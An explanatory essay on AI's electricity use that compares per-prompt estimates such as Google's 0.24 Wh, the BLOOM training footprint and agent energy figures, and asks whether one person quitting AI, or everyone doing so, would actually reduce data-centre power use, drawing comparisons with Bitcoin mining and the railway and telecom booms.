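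When training ended, power use would have fallen by 55% if everything had been left on, and by 87% if the servers had been turned off. With everything on, the remaining share is larger than for the Brookhaven server because it includes shared equipment and because Jean Zay's idle servers drew a larger share of their full power.

### What Google counted for Gemini

Google has published an unusually detailed breakdown of the electricity used by a large commercial service, its Gemini assistant. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and their Google colleagues (2025) measured the machines that ran Gemini in May 2025. For each model, they divided the electricity used over a day or more by the number of prompts. They reported an average of 0.24 Wh per prompt for the model that handled the median text prompt.

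| Component | Energy per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators in active machines | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory in active machines | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The baseline is more than 10% of the total, because active machines have a baseline too, which Google counts in the first two rows. In the chatbot example, the baseline is 29% of the server's power at full load. If the same share applied to Google's active machines, their baseline would add another 0.06 Wh, bringing baseline electricity to about a third of the 0.24 Wh before any building overhead. This is only a rough estimate, since Google designs many of its own chips.

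Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, to match how other researchers had measured AI. It counts only the active accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Including the other components at those sites would raise the figure to 0.17 Wh, so about half of the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh comes from leaving out equipment and the other half from choosing efficient sites.

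Even the wider figure excludes training, the networks outside Google's data centres and users' own devices. Energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, according to Elsworth and colleagues, who attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines.

Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would give too low a total, because 0.24 Wh is a median and doesn't reflect the size of the largest requests. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled the use of AI at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. One visible prompt can also set off several hidden ones, for instance when an AI agent calls other tools. Together, these effects made the simple multiplication too low by a factor of about 3.4. This factor depends on many assumptions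 about what people ask and which models answer, but it is hard to dispute that the simple multiplication gives too low a total.

### How BLOOM's footprint doubled

Luccioni and colleagues estimated that the GPUs that trained the language model BLOOM used 433,196 kWh, which caused 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. They then added 14.6 tonnes for the computers' idle power and 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the servers and GPUs, both of which most earlier studies had left out. Including them raised the total to 50.5 tonnes, about twice the original figure.

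The site's electricity use less than doubled. Idle power added 256,646 kWh, or 59%, and the rest of the increase came from the factories. The 256,646 kWh seems to cover only the 64 kW that idle servers drew, not the 27 kW for network, storage and cooling. Including those 27 kW at the same rate would add roughly 107,000 kWh and 6 tonnes.

The manufacturing figure covers only part of the emissions from making the servers. The researchers assumed that the servers would last six years and attributed to BLOOM the share for the months it used them. That is a reasonable way to divide the emissions, but cancelling the training run after the servers had arrived would not have avoided any of them.

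### Whose electricity is it, and what would change?

Researchers who assess environmental impacts distinguish between two kinds of accounting. Attributional accounting asks what share of a total belongs to a particular use. The shares should add up to the total, so somebody has to be charged for the baseline. Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt and BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes are both attributional. Consequential accounting asks what would change if the use didn't take place:

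consequence of a use = electricity with it − electricity without it

The two can differ greatly. Suppose two research groups share Jean Zay, and each is charged for half of the 27 kW that the network, storage and cooling draw even when the servers are off. If one group leaves, its share falls from 13.5 kW to zero, but the equipment still draws 27 kW, and the other group is now charged for all of it.

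The persistence argument is about what would happen without AI, so it needs consequential accounting, which estimates the effects of a change. The 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 is an attributional figure. Neither that total nor an average per prompt can show how much of that electricity people would save by giving up AI.

A consequential answer also depends on what exactly stops and what happens next. For the chatbot server at 90% utilisation, the possibilities include:

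| Change | Effect on electricity use |
|---|---|
| One person sends one request fewer | 0.28 Wh saved |
| All requests stop, and the model stays loaded | Power falls by 5.1 kW (69%) |
| All requests stop, and the operator unloads the model | Power falls by 5.5 kW (75%) |
| The operator switches the server off | Power falls by 7.35 kW (100%) |
| Another customer gives the server equally demanding work | No change |

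The server's electricity use continues in full only in the last case. Idle power alone can support a much weaker version of the argument, that about a quarter to a third of this server's consumption would continue while the owner left it on.

These figures cover an existing server. Over a longer period, lower demand could also affect how much new capacity companies build and whether they keep old data centres open. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) separates AI's direct footprint from wider effects such as rebound, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. A full account of the consequences would also have to include these wider effects, which are even harder to count.

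Comparisons with mining should use the same accounting method for both. Digiconomist's figure for a Bitcoin transaction is attributional, meaning it assigns each transaction a share of the network's total electricity use. Comparing it with the 0.28 Wh saved by skipping a chatbot request would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two.

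## Does one person's decision to stop using AI reduce electricity use?

A person who stops using a chatbot saves the extra electricity that servers would have used to answer their requests. The servers stay on, because nobody unplugs one when a single customer leaves. Over months and years, though, lower demand could lead the company to buy fewer servers.

When one person stops using AI, the immediate electricity saving is tiny but nearly certain, as long as nobody else uses the computing time. The decision nearly always leaves the number of servers the company later buys unchanged, because one person's requests are such a small part of what a server handles. Occasionally, though, losing those requests could keep the company from buying another server.

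### The chance of preventing a whole server

Philosophers have argued about this kind of effect for decades, often using the example of chickens. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a shopper at a supermarket's butcher's counter whose choice doesn't seem to change how many chickens the shop orders, although the industry would raise far fewer if several hundred thousand people stopped buying them. This is awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because each purchase looks harmless even though the purchases together cause a lot of suffering.

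One response is to divide the total harm by the number of shoppers and assign everyone an equal share. Kagan rejects this because a person's share "has no particular connection at all to the actual results" of what that person did. Average electricity per prompt has the same problem because it is also a share of a total.

Kagan's own answer relies on thresholds. If the shop orders chickens in crates of 25, most sales change nothing, but every 25th sale triggers an order for another crate. A shopper who doesn't know which sale will trigger the order has a 1-in-25 chance of preventing it by not buying a chicken, so the expected effect is one fewer chicken ordered.

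The same reasoning works for servers. If a company adds capacity in blocks that each handle *N* requests a day, then

expected saving = requests skipped × marginal electricity + (requests skipped ÷ *N*) × baseline electricity of one block

The chatbot server in the earlier example draws 2.26 kW with no requests, and each request adds 0.28 Wh. Suppose the company buys one such server for every 432,000 requests a day, which keeps its servers 90% busy. Suppose also that a person who used to send ten requests a day stops sending them.

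- The immediate saving is 10 × 0.28 = 2.8 Wh a day.
- There is a 10-in-432,000 chance, or 1 in 43,200, that the company needs one server fewer. Other customers' requests would move to the remaining servers, so the company would save only the missing server's baseline, which is 54 kWh a day. Multiplying that by the chance gives 1.3 Wh.

The total is 4.1 Wh a day, or 0.41 Wh per request, which is also the average for a server that is 90% busy. The average can therefore be a good estimate of what one person saves, but only if server capacity rises and falls with demand.

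The size of the block doesn't change the expected saving. If the company added 10,000 servers at a time, the chance of preventing a purchase would fall to 1 in 432 million, but the saving would be 10,000 times as large.

In a growing industry, one person's decision to stop using AI delays the purchase of new servers. If demand grows by one server's worth every day, ten fewer requests a day postpone each purchase by two seconds. Two seconds of a server's baseline power is also 1.3 Wh.

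### Spare capacity and waiting customers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the threshold reply. Shops throw away unsold chicken and suppliers keep extra stock, so a small drop in sales may not reduce orders from farms. One shopper's chance of affecting the number of chickens raised could then be much lower than 1 in 25, and the expected effect much smaller than one chicken.

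AI companies have buffers too, including the idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges. If a company keeps one spare server for every ten it needs, lower demand will eventually reduce the number of spares as well, and the threshold argument still holds. But if it has bought far more servers than it can use, losing a few customers won't change its plans for a long time.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) suggests comparing the buffer with the number of people willing to change their behaviour. If a company has 10% more servers than it needs and only 1% of its customers leave, those customers don't reduce its capacity even as a group. If enough people leave to use up the buffer, each of them has a realistic chance of being the one whose departure causes the company to reduce capacity.

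Buffers matter less for AI than for chicken, because a chicken at the counter has already been killed, while the electricity for answering a request hasn't been used when someone decides not to send it. In the example, 2.8 of the 4.1 Wh doesn't depend on what the company buys, though batching would make that part smaller on a busy server.

Unmet demand from other customers is a bigger problem for the person who abstains, because it can cancel the immediate saving too. If the company has more work than its servers can handle, it will give the freed computing time to somebody else or use it for training. Similarly, when a Bitcoin user cancels a payment, another payment can take its place in the block.

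| What happens after someone stops sending ten requests a day | Expected saving per day |
|---|---|
| The company buys fewer servers in proportion to demand | 4.1 Wh |
| The company keeps the same servers, and the freed time stays unused | 2.8 Wh |
| The company keeps the same servers, and other work fills half the freed time | 1.4 Wh |
| The company keeps the same servers, and other work fills all of it | 0 Wh |

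One person's decision to stop using AI probably has almost no effect on capacity at the moment. Spencer and Singh expect a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027 (*Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a 2026 IEA report). While chips are that scarce, manufacturers can probably sell all they make, even if some people stop using chatbots. Ritchie points out in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the IEA's other scenarios for 2030 differ from its central one by only about 100 TWh, because construction times and bottlenecks have already "locked in" much of the supply.

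The immediate saving is harder to judge. Even during a chip shortage, some chips may be idle at four in the morning. Companies can use quiet hours for work that isn't urgent, but they don't publish how often they do.

### How much electricity does a request use?

Several estimates for a typical text query are close to 0.3 Wh. Google reported a median of 0.24 Wh, excluding training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an average of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT without explaining how the company calculated it. Microsoft researchers modelled large-scale services in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* and estimated a median of 0.31 Wh, with half of queries using between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

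*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. That figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which skipping the message can't save.

Queries with long inputs use much more electricity. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimates of 2.5 Wh for a query with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh for one with 75,000.

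AI agents use even more electricity. An agent plans a task, runs programs or searches, reads the results and decides what to do next, so one instruction can set off many calls to a model. Spencer and Singh estimate 1.14 Wh for a standard agent request and about 50 Wh for one with reasoning, in which the model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Both estimates assume four to six calls and include only the electricity used by GPUs. The researchers calculated them from measurements of one open model and say they indicate only the order of magnitude. Ritchie notes that GPUs can account for as little as half of a data centre's electricity, so the totals could be about 2.3 Wh and 100 Wh.

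Electricity use per message varies widely between two users of the coding agent Claude Code, according to estimates based on their records. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates that a median session, with five user messages and 24 calls to the model, uses 41 Wh, or about 8 Wh per message. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, estimates 150 Wh per message, with a plausible range of 60 to 290 Wh, in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026).

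Hausfather typed 1,138 messages in eight weeks, which led to more than 14,000 model calls. These processed 3.2 billion tokens, about 96% of which were earlier material that the agent reread at each step. Rereading takes less energy than processing new text, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less. Both writers counted their tokens precisely but had to assume the energy per token. The Climate Brink used Couch's assumptions for one of its three methods, so the two estimates aren't fully independent. The estimates differ mostly because Hausfather's median session processed around ten million tokens and Couch's about 592,000.

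### A year of light use and a year of heavy use

The light user in this table sends ten text queries a day. The agent user makes 24 requests a day, which is Ritchie's example of heavy use.

| User | Electricity per request | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Light user | 0.3 Wh | 1.1 kWh |
| Light user, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | 2.2 kWh |
| Agent user, without reasoning | 2.3 Wh | 20 kWh |
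| Agent user, with reasoning | 100 Wh | 876 kWh |
| Hausfather, about 20 messages a day | 150 Wh | 1,100 kWh |

An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, according to Ostrovsky. The light user therefore uses less electricity on AI in a year than a household uses in an hour, while the agent user with reasoning adds about 8% to a household's annual use. Someone who uses agents only on weekdays would add proportionally less.

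These figures are averages, so they show roughly what someone would save by quitting if capacity followed demand. If other customers are waiting to use the freed capacity, the saving could be smaller or even zero. Heavy users are much more likely to affect capacity. It would take 43,200 light users to keep the example server 90% busy, but only about 60 people who use as much as Hausfather.

### Masley's case against worrying

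Andy Masley, a writer and former physics teacher, argues that nobody should avoid chatbots for the sake of the climate. Masley's *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* starts from 0.3 Wh per prompt and adds shares of training, chip manufacture and data transmission, along with idle chips and cooling. The total is 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt, about 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions. Masley says it takes about 1,000 prompts to raise a person's emissions by 1% for a day, but the same figures give 1,500, which slightly strengthens the argument.

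Masley responds to the usual objection, that small amounts add up when millions of people use chatbots, by arguing that everything else those people do adds up as well. If chatbots cause a hundred-thousandth of each person's emissions, they cause about a hundred-thousandth of everyone's, so people who want to cut emissions should start with something larger. Skipping one flight to Europe, for example, saves as much as skipping 10 million prompts.

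For text chats, this is convincing. It also overstates what a person could save by quitting, because it includes training and manufacturing that have already happened. AI as a whole uses much more than a hundred-thousandth of the world's electricity, but text chats seem to be a small part of that. Ritchie cites a calculation from the IEA report in which people send 10 billion queries a day and each uses a generous 1 Wh. That comes to 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The companies don't publish what the rest was for. It probably includes training, video generation, business software, search summaries and social media feeds, so a person who closes a chatbot account may still use AI many times a day.

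Masley also argues that chatting can reduce emissions, because people who spend hours reading a chatbot's answers aren't driving or shopping. This argument is weaker, because a chatbot that saves someone an hour of work also frees an hour they could spend driving.

Masley limits this argument to chatbots, and it doesn't carry over to agents. An agent can keep working while its user does something else, and several can run at once. The Climate Brink calls the low chatbot figures "basically right" but says they no longer match the way many engineers and scientists use AI. According to the same article, a calculator that Masley published in June 2026 puts one agent session at about 459 Wh, roughly as much as 1,500 typical prompts. Couch compares a median day of coding with agents, at 1,300 Wh, to running an extra refrigerator. That much is worth considering, though for most people a flight or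 a car still matters more.

### When a typical query is the wrong number

In a November 2026 paper, Garland and Heneghan criticize people who multiply a typical query's electricity use by the number of questions asked. One of their examples is a Washington Post article's claim that 100 questions use about as much electricity as heating a burrito. That claim holds only if requests use no more electricity on average than the median request does.

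Their model estimates the energy of one request as

power × (input tokens × time per input token + output tokens × time per output token) × building overhead × 1.31

The factor of 1.31 allows for uneven demand, networking and spare machines. Because companies keep the designs of their large models secret, Garland and Heneghan applied the formula to four possible designs and six kinds of task. The median request used 0.297 Wh and the mean request 0.797 Wh. An ordinary chat averaged 0.26 Wh and a difficult problem 5.46 Wh. A hundred requests would therefore use about 80 Wh, whereas multiplying the median by 100 gives only 30 Wh.

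They then simulated many versions of an Australian university with 20,000 students, varying how many people use AI, how often and for what. They also counted the calls to AI models that agents and other software make without anyone typing a message.

| | 2026, observed use | 2026, with university support | 2030, heavy use of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages people send per year | 17.2 million | 32.1 million | 64.6 million |
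| Calls to AI models per year | 19.4 million | 44.2 million | 140.2 million |
| Messages × 0.297 Wh | 5.1 MWh | 9.5 MWh | 19.2 MWh |
| Electricity in the full model | 17.3 MWh | 53.9 MWh | 287.4 MWh |
| Full model ÷ simple multiplication | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15 |

Using the mean instead of the median corrects most of the error for observed use in 2026. It corrects much less of it in the other two scenarios, where agents and other software make more of the calls, often with much longer inputs. In the 2030 scenario, agents use about 78% of the electricity.

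Some evidence supports the model. Its median is close to the figures from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, even though Garland and Heneghan didn't adjust it to match them. Its estimates of how fast chips produce text were within a factor of two of the measured speed in 12 of 13 test cases. But the mix of tasks and the number of agent calls are assumptions, and the 17.3 MWh could plausibly be from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. The 2030 scenario also assumes that AI stays as efficient as it is today. If AI became eight times as efficient, the 287.4 MWh would fall to about 36 MWh.

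None of this undermines Masley's conclusion about ordinary chats. Even the corrected 2026 total of 17.3 MWh is less than 1 kWh per student. It averages about 2 kW over the year, roughly a quarter of what the example server draws when it is 90% busy. If everyone at the university gave up AI, the provider might still need the same number of servers, though in the 2030 scenario it could do without four or five.

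## Would the data centres keep running if everyone stopped using AI?

If everyone stopped using AI, most of the world's data centres would keep running, because most of what they do isn't AI. But AI's electricity use would probably fall by more than half within weeks, and almost all of it would be gone within about five years.

### The case for persistence

Most of the electricity data centres use still goes to services other than AI, such as email and banking, which people would need even if they stopped using AI. AI-focused sites also have grid connections that other businesses want, as the rush to convert Bitcoin mines shows.

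AI chips, unlike mining machines, can do other kinds of work. They can also stay useful for years. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, as saying that GPUs the company shipped six years ago are "still running at full utilisation today".

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s offers some support too. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, says that investors lost heavily but hardly any of the lines went unused. The historian Margaret O'Mara says in the same article that AI infrastructure "certainly will be worth something to someone in the longer term". The blog post *When the AI boom subsides, the data centers will remain* goes further and predicts "a ton of new infrastructure that can't easily be turned down".

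### Other services don't keep AI's share running

Suppose AI disappeared and nothing else changed. In 2025 terms, data centres would then use

330 TWh + *s* × 155 TWh

where *s* is the share of AI's electricity use that continues. If *s* is zero, data centres still use 330 TWh, or 68% of the original total. Someone could look at that 68% and conclude that the servers had carried on just as the persistence argument predicted, even though none of AI's own electricity use had survived.

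For *s* to be much above zero, demand for non-AI computing would have to rise a lot. The end of AI wouldn't lead to more bank transfers or email. People might go back to ordinary web searches, but those run mostly on ordinary servers.

The answer also depends on what people mean by AI. If they gave up only text chatbots, AI's other uses would keep many accelerators in use. Here, "everyone stopped using AI" means that businesses and scientists stop too. That is much less likely, but the argument that the data centres would keep running has to hold even in that case.

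### The first days

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, an average of 17.7 GW. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much of that goes to answering requests, so suppose 60% does and the other 40% goes to training and research. Suppose also that idle servers draw 30% of their normal power with models loaded and 25% without, roughly like the Brookhaven server.

| What has stopped | Power still in use | Share of normal |
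|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.7 GW | 100% |
| Requests | 10.3 GW | 58% |
| Requests and training, with every server left on | 4.4 GW | 25% |
| Requests and training, with every server off | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Users control only the first step. A company might finish a training run if it thought customers would return. But training is expensive, and a company whose products nobody uses would soon struggle to raise more money.

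The remaining 4.4 GW would cost the owners about $1.9 billion a year at 5 cents per kWh, or about $1,000 per server, including cooling. At that price, some owners might leave a few servers on through neglect or in the hope that demand would return. Most would have no reason to, because a server takes only minutes to restart. Some network equipment and cooling would run a little longer, until someone closed the building.

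If everyone stopped using AI, the data centres would keep using electricity at first, but mainly for training and idle machines rather than the "other purposes" people usually have in mind.

### How far can revenue fall before the machines stop?

Owners may prefer to find new customers, even at very low prices, rather than shut the data centres down. The lowest price they can accept depends on which costs they would avoid by shutting down.

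Vitalik Buterin's cost table of October 2026, which gave the 46% electricity share for mining, also covers AI inference. EconoTimes lists every entry:

| Cost | Mining, per bitcoin | Share | AI inference, per GPU-year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $37,600 | 40.1% | $19,900 | 75.8% |
| Electricity | $43,000 | 45.9% | $1,260 | 4.8% |
| Labour | $3,200 | 3.4% | $1,400 | 5.3% |
| Rent | $2,500 | 2.7% | $900 | 3.4% |
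| Other | $7,400 | 7.9% | $2,800 | 10.7% |
| Total | $93,700 | 100% | $26,260 | 100% |

The two totals measure different things, so they don't show whether mining or AI uses more electricity. But the shares are enough to apply the shutdown rule, under which a machine is worth running as long as it earns more than its avoidable costs. If the owner can escape everything except the price of the equipment, then

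fall in revenue that stops the machine = 1 − avoidable cost ÷ full cost = equipment's share of full cost

A miner just covering its full costs would stop once revenue fell by 40%, while an AI operator in the same position would keep running until it fell by 76%.

An hour of AI computing on one GPU costs $3.00 in total, or 73 cents excluding equipment. An operator who could charge only $1 an hour would lose money on the investment, but would lose more by switching off.

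Rent and wages may be hard to avoid in the short run. If electricity is the only avoidable cost, the thresholds become 54% for mining and 95% for AI. Doubling the price of electricity would raise AI's full cost by less than 5%.

The rule is only approximate. In December 2026, a bitcoin was worth $41,399, 56% less than the $93,700 in the table, so by this rule the average miner should have stopped. Yet mining difficulty was forecast to fall by less than 7%. Miners' costs vary widely, and some hadn't had time to react.

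Even so, the large difference in thresholds supports part of the persistence argument. AI chips can keep running through a price collapse that would switch off most mining machines. Britain's railways survived for the same reason. According to Odlyzko, they earned enough to pay their running expenses, though they never repaid many of their investors.

The railways still had passengers, but if everyone stopped using AI, the data centres would have no customers. The 76% threshold describes a fall in what customers pay, so it assumes there are still customers. The high equipment cost makes AI operators willing to accept almost any price, but a chip that nobody paid to use would not earn the 73 cents needed to justify running it.

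### Who else would rent the chips?

Nvidia's best evidence that old chips stay useful is the second-hand market. Mihir Kshirsagar's *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025) describes Nvidia's account of this market as a "value cascade", in which chips first train new models, then run trained models, and finally do bulk scientific computing. If everyone stopped using AI, the first two uses would disappear, and scientific computing would have to take all the chips at once.

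Kshirsagar doubts that the cascade of used chips to new buyers works well even while people are using AI. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, far more than buyers of used chips could absorb at good prices. A buyer also needs power, cooling and expertise, and the companies that have these are mostly the ones trying to sell chips.

Rents have since held up better than Kshirsagar expected. The rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025, which Kshirsagar thought was little more than the running cost. Buterin, however, estimates the running cost at only 73 cents an hour. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the rent was $3.28 in September 2026, up 22% in a month. In November, the newspaper 星島日報 (2026) reported in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year,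 while Nvidia's share price had fallen by almost half since October.

Compute Exchange also opened an organised market for used H100 and A100 chips in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

These prices are volatile and vary by measure. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour according to one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, as reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

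Still, $2.74 is nearly four times the running cost in Buterin's table. The table probably describes a newer chip than the H100. Electricity for an H100, including cooling, would cost only about 6 cents an hour at 5 cents per kWh, so the chip is well worth running at present.

The rise in H100 rents is good evidence that AI chips don't become worthless after two or three years, but we can infer very little from it about a world without AI. 정 attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips, and those companies wanted the H100s for AI.

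### How much other work is there?

Scientific simulation is the most obvious alternative use. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the world rankings in 2025, draws about 30 megawatts when it runs its benchmark at full speed. It would take about 590 such machines to use 17.7 GW. Governments and universities might run many more simulations if computing became nearly free, but they would also need people to write the programs and study the results. Many simulations also need very precise arithmetic, and Nvidia has reduced support for it in some of its recent AI chips.

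Cryptocurrency mining would need fewer people. An unnamed expert quoted by Transformer suggests an abandoned AI data centre could be useful for mining "for cents on a dollar". AI accelerators can't compete with ASICs at mining Bitcoin, so they would have to mine something else.

One existing candidate is Pearl, a currency whose miners do the kind of arithmetic that AI uses, but on random numbers. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) describes a study of Pearl. The reported 112 megawatts is about 0.6% of what AI-focused data centres drew on average in 2025. Ethereum's miners drew about 2.6 GW just before the Merge, or 15% of the average for AI-focused data centres in 2025.

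A new currency seems very unlikely to absorb the rest. At 5 cents per kWh, 155 TWh costs $7.75 billion a year, so miners would need at least that much revenue to pay for electricity alone. All of Bitcoin's miners together would earn only about $6.8 billion a year at Bitcoin's early December 2026 price. The new currency would have to pay miners more than Bitcoin does, while a great many GPU owners were selling the coins they had just mined.

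Lower prices would attract some new users. Suppose that non-AI work on accelerators is now a twentieth of AI's, and that its users keep spending the same amount after rents fall from $2.74 to 73 cents. They could buy 3.75 times as much computing, which would fill about 19% of the chips AI had vacated. To fill them all, users would have to increase their computing twentyfold and spend more than five times as much at the lower price.

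Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist, is pessimistic about moving ordinary services onto these machines. "A GPU-based data center is not good for much else," he told Transformer, adding that it's a poor place for storage or backup. The main problem is that ordinary services already have servers that suit them better. Many AI sites are also far from the people who would use such services, but this matters less because a signal can cross the United States and come back in under a tenth of a second, as a reader of the Transformer article points out.

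Owners could replace the accelerators with ordinary servers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) agrees that some AI data centres could take on less demanding work. But unless there were more of that work to do, the converted sites would mostly take it from existing data centres, some of which would close, and total electricity use would hardly change.

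The one partial test of what happens when AI computers lack customers comes from China, where a building boom ran ahead of demand. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, cites local reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused in early 2025. "Up to 80%" is a loose figure, and unused machines may still have been on. But other industries evidently hadn't rushed to use them, and AI itself was growing at the time.

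No one has measured how much of AI's computing capacity other users would take over if its price collapsed. A tenth or a fifth seems plausible, and half would be surprising.

### When the chips wear out

Chips that did find other work would eventually need replacing. Estimates of how long they last vary a lot, partly because the people making them have different events in mind:

- Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts their useful life at one to three years, counting both wear and competition from better chips.
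- Experts who spoke to CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expect 18 months to three years of training, followed by several years of lighter work. They say companies usually replace the processors in ordinary data centres every five to seven years.
- The economist Tim DeStefano estimates in *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* that AI chips may physically last five to ten years but make financial sense for only three to five.

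Competition from new chips would matter much less if AI ended. Kshirsagar (Princeton CITP) argues that a site with limited power can earn far more by using it for newer, more efficient chips. But without AI there would be plenty of spare power, and companies would have little reason to design or buy new accelerators, so an old chip could stay in use until it failed.

Most AI chips are also young, because the industry has grown so fast. Suppose that companies install 50% more each year than the year before, that every chip lasts exactly five years, and that all chips use the same amount of electricity. If they stopped buying new ones but kept every existing chip busy, electricity use would fall as follows:

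| Years after the last purchase | Electricity use, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 0% |

This is close to the most that could remain, because it assumes other users take every chip. If they took only a fifth of the chips, less than 13% of AI's original electricity use would remain after three years, unless the owners kept the newest chips and discarded the oldest.

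The new users might not pay enough to replace the chips. In Buterin's table, a chip that somebody already owns is worth running if it earns 73 cents an hour, but a new one is worth buying only if it earns about $3.00 an hour. Work that pays between those amounts will keep the old chips running until they break, and will end when they do. AI would then look much more like mining, where an ASIC that can't earn back its price isn't replaced either.

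The largest long-term effect would come from data centres that companies never built. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to use 465 TWh in 2030, so ending AI would prevent 310 TWh of growth, twice what those sites used in 2025. Companies might still build a few of the planned sites for other purposes.

### Dark fibre and idle power stations

The telecoms bust of the early 2000s is the usual precedent for infrastructure that outlasts a boom. In the 1990s, people widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but according to Odlyzko, it was doubling every year. Companies laid far too much optical fibre, and Lovins writes that 97% of it still carried no signals in 2002.

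The fibre survived, and later internet companies benefited from it. But unused, or "dark", fibre uses no electricity, because the equipment that sends light through a cable can stay off until there is traffic to carry. Most of the expected electricity use therefore did not appear for several years. The debts remained, however. Kshirsagar counts 47 local telephone companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and the equipment maker Lucent wrote off $3.5 billion it had lent to customers.

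Accelerators would also be less useful to leave behind than fibre, which can sit in the ground for decades before anyone needs it. Much of the original cost of fibre networks went into digging trenches and laying ducts, which last even longer. An AI site's building, substation and power lines are comparable to those ducts. The economist Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions, sees AI data centres as production capacity rather than infrastructure, like "very expensive steel plants", which shut down when they have no orders.

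Power companies made a similar mistake between 1997 and 2003, when they ordered more than 225 GW of new American generating capacity, partly because they expected computers to need it. Most of it proved unnecessary, and Lovins, a physicist who has worked on energy efficiency for half a century, writes that demand took a decade or two to catch up.

Lovins warned in May 2025 that AI could lead to the same result, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. A data centre takes about two years to build, while a gas-fired power station takes four to six years or more. A utility may therefore have to commit to a power station before it knows whether the data centre will open or still have customers 20 years later.

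Lovins underestimated how fast AI's electricity use would grow. He put AI at 11% of data-centre electricity in 2025, whereas the IEA later put AI-focused sites at about a third. But his warning was that power supply could outlast the demand for it, and rapid growth makes that more expensive if it happens.

An unused gas-fired power station, like dark fibre, loses money but uses almost no energy, because it burns fuel only when someone wants its electricity. Wind and solar farms cost almost nothing to run once they are built, so they would keep generating if AI companies stopped buying their output. Their electricity would go to other customers, whose supply might otherwise have come from coal or gas. Total electricity generation would still fall, mostly at fossil-fuel plants.

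Even if the servers weren't reused, cheaper power could also encourage other industries, including mining, to use more electricity. With bitcoin at $41,399, miners' revenue can pay for 136 TWh a year at 5 cents per kWh. If the end of AI lowered their average price to a hypothetical 4 cents, the same revenue would pay for 170 TWh. The extra 34 TWh would cancel about a fifth of the electricity saved by ending AI.

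### Paying for power that nobody uses

Utilities increasingly protect themselves with minimum-payment (take-or-pay) contracts. The customer promises to pay for most or all of the power it has reserved, whether or not it uses it. Many of these contracts also include a fee for leaving early.

Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts at 5 cents per kWh and agrees to pay for at least 80. At full power it pays $5,000 an hour. At 80 megawatts or less it pays $4,000, even with everything switched off. A utility's accounts could therefore show steady income from a data centre that hadn't used any electricity for months.

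These contracts weaken one reason for switching off, because cutting electricity use below the minimum saves the owner nothing. In Buterin's table, an AI operator with such a contract could tolerate an 81% fall in revenue instead of 76%. For a miner, the figure would rise from 40% to 86%, so the miner could withstand a larger fall than the AI operator. The usual contrast, in which miners shut down first, depends on their being able to stop paying for power when they stop using it.

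In practice the effect is often smaller, because a minimum payment may cover only the cost of power stations and lines, with each kilowatt-hour charged separately. Even if electricity were free, an AI operator would have no reason to run chips that earned nothing, though it might rent the space to a Bitcoin miner, whose machines need little besides power.

Lovins also sees a serious weakness in the contracts. A data centre's developer may be a small subsidiary that a large company set up to protect its own assets, and if the project fails, the subsidiary can go bankrupt and stop paying. Lovins proposes requiring developers to insure their promised payments or back them with a bond. An independent insurer would then price the risk, and the cover should be cheap if failure is as unlikely as developers say.

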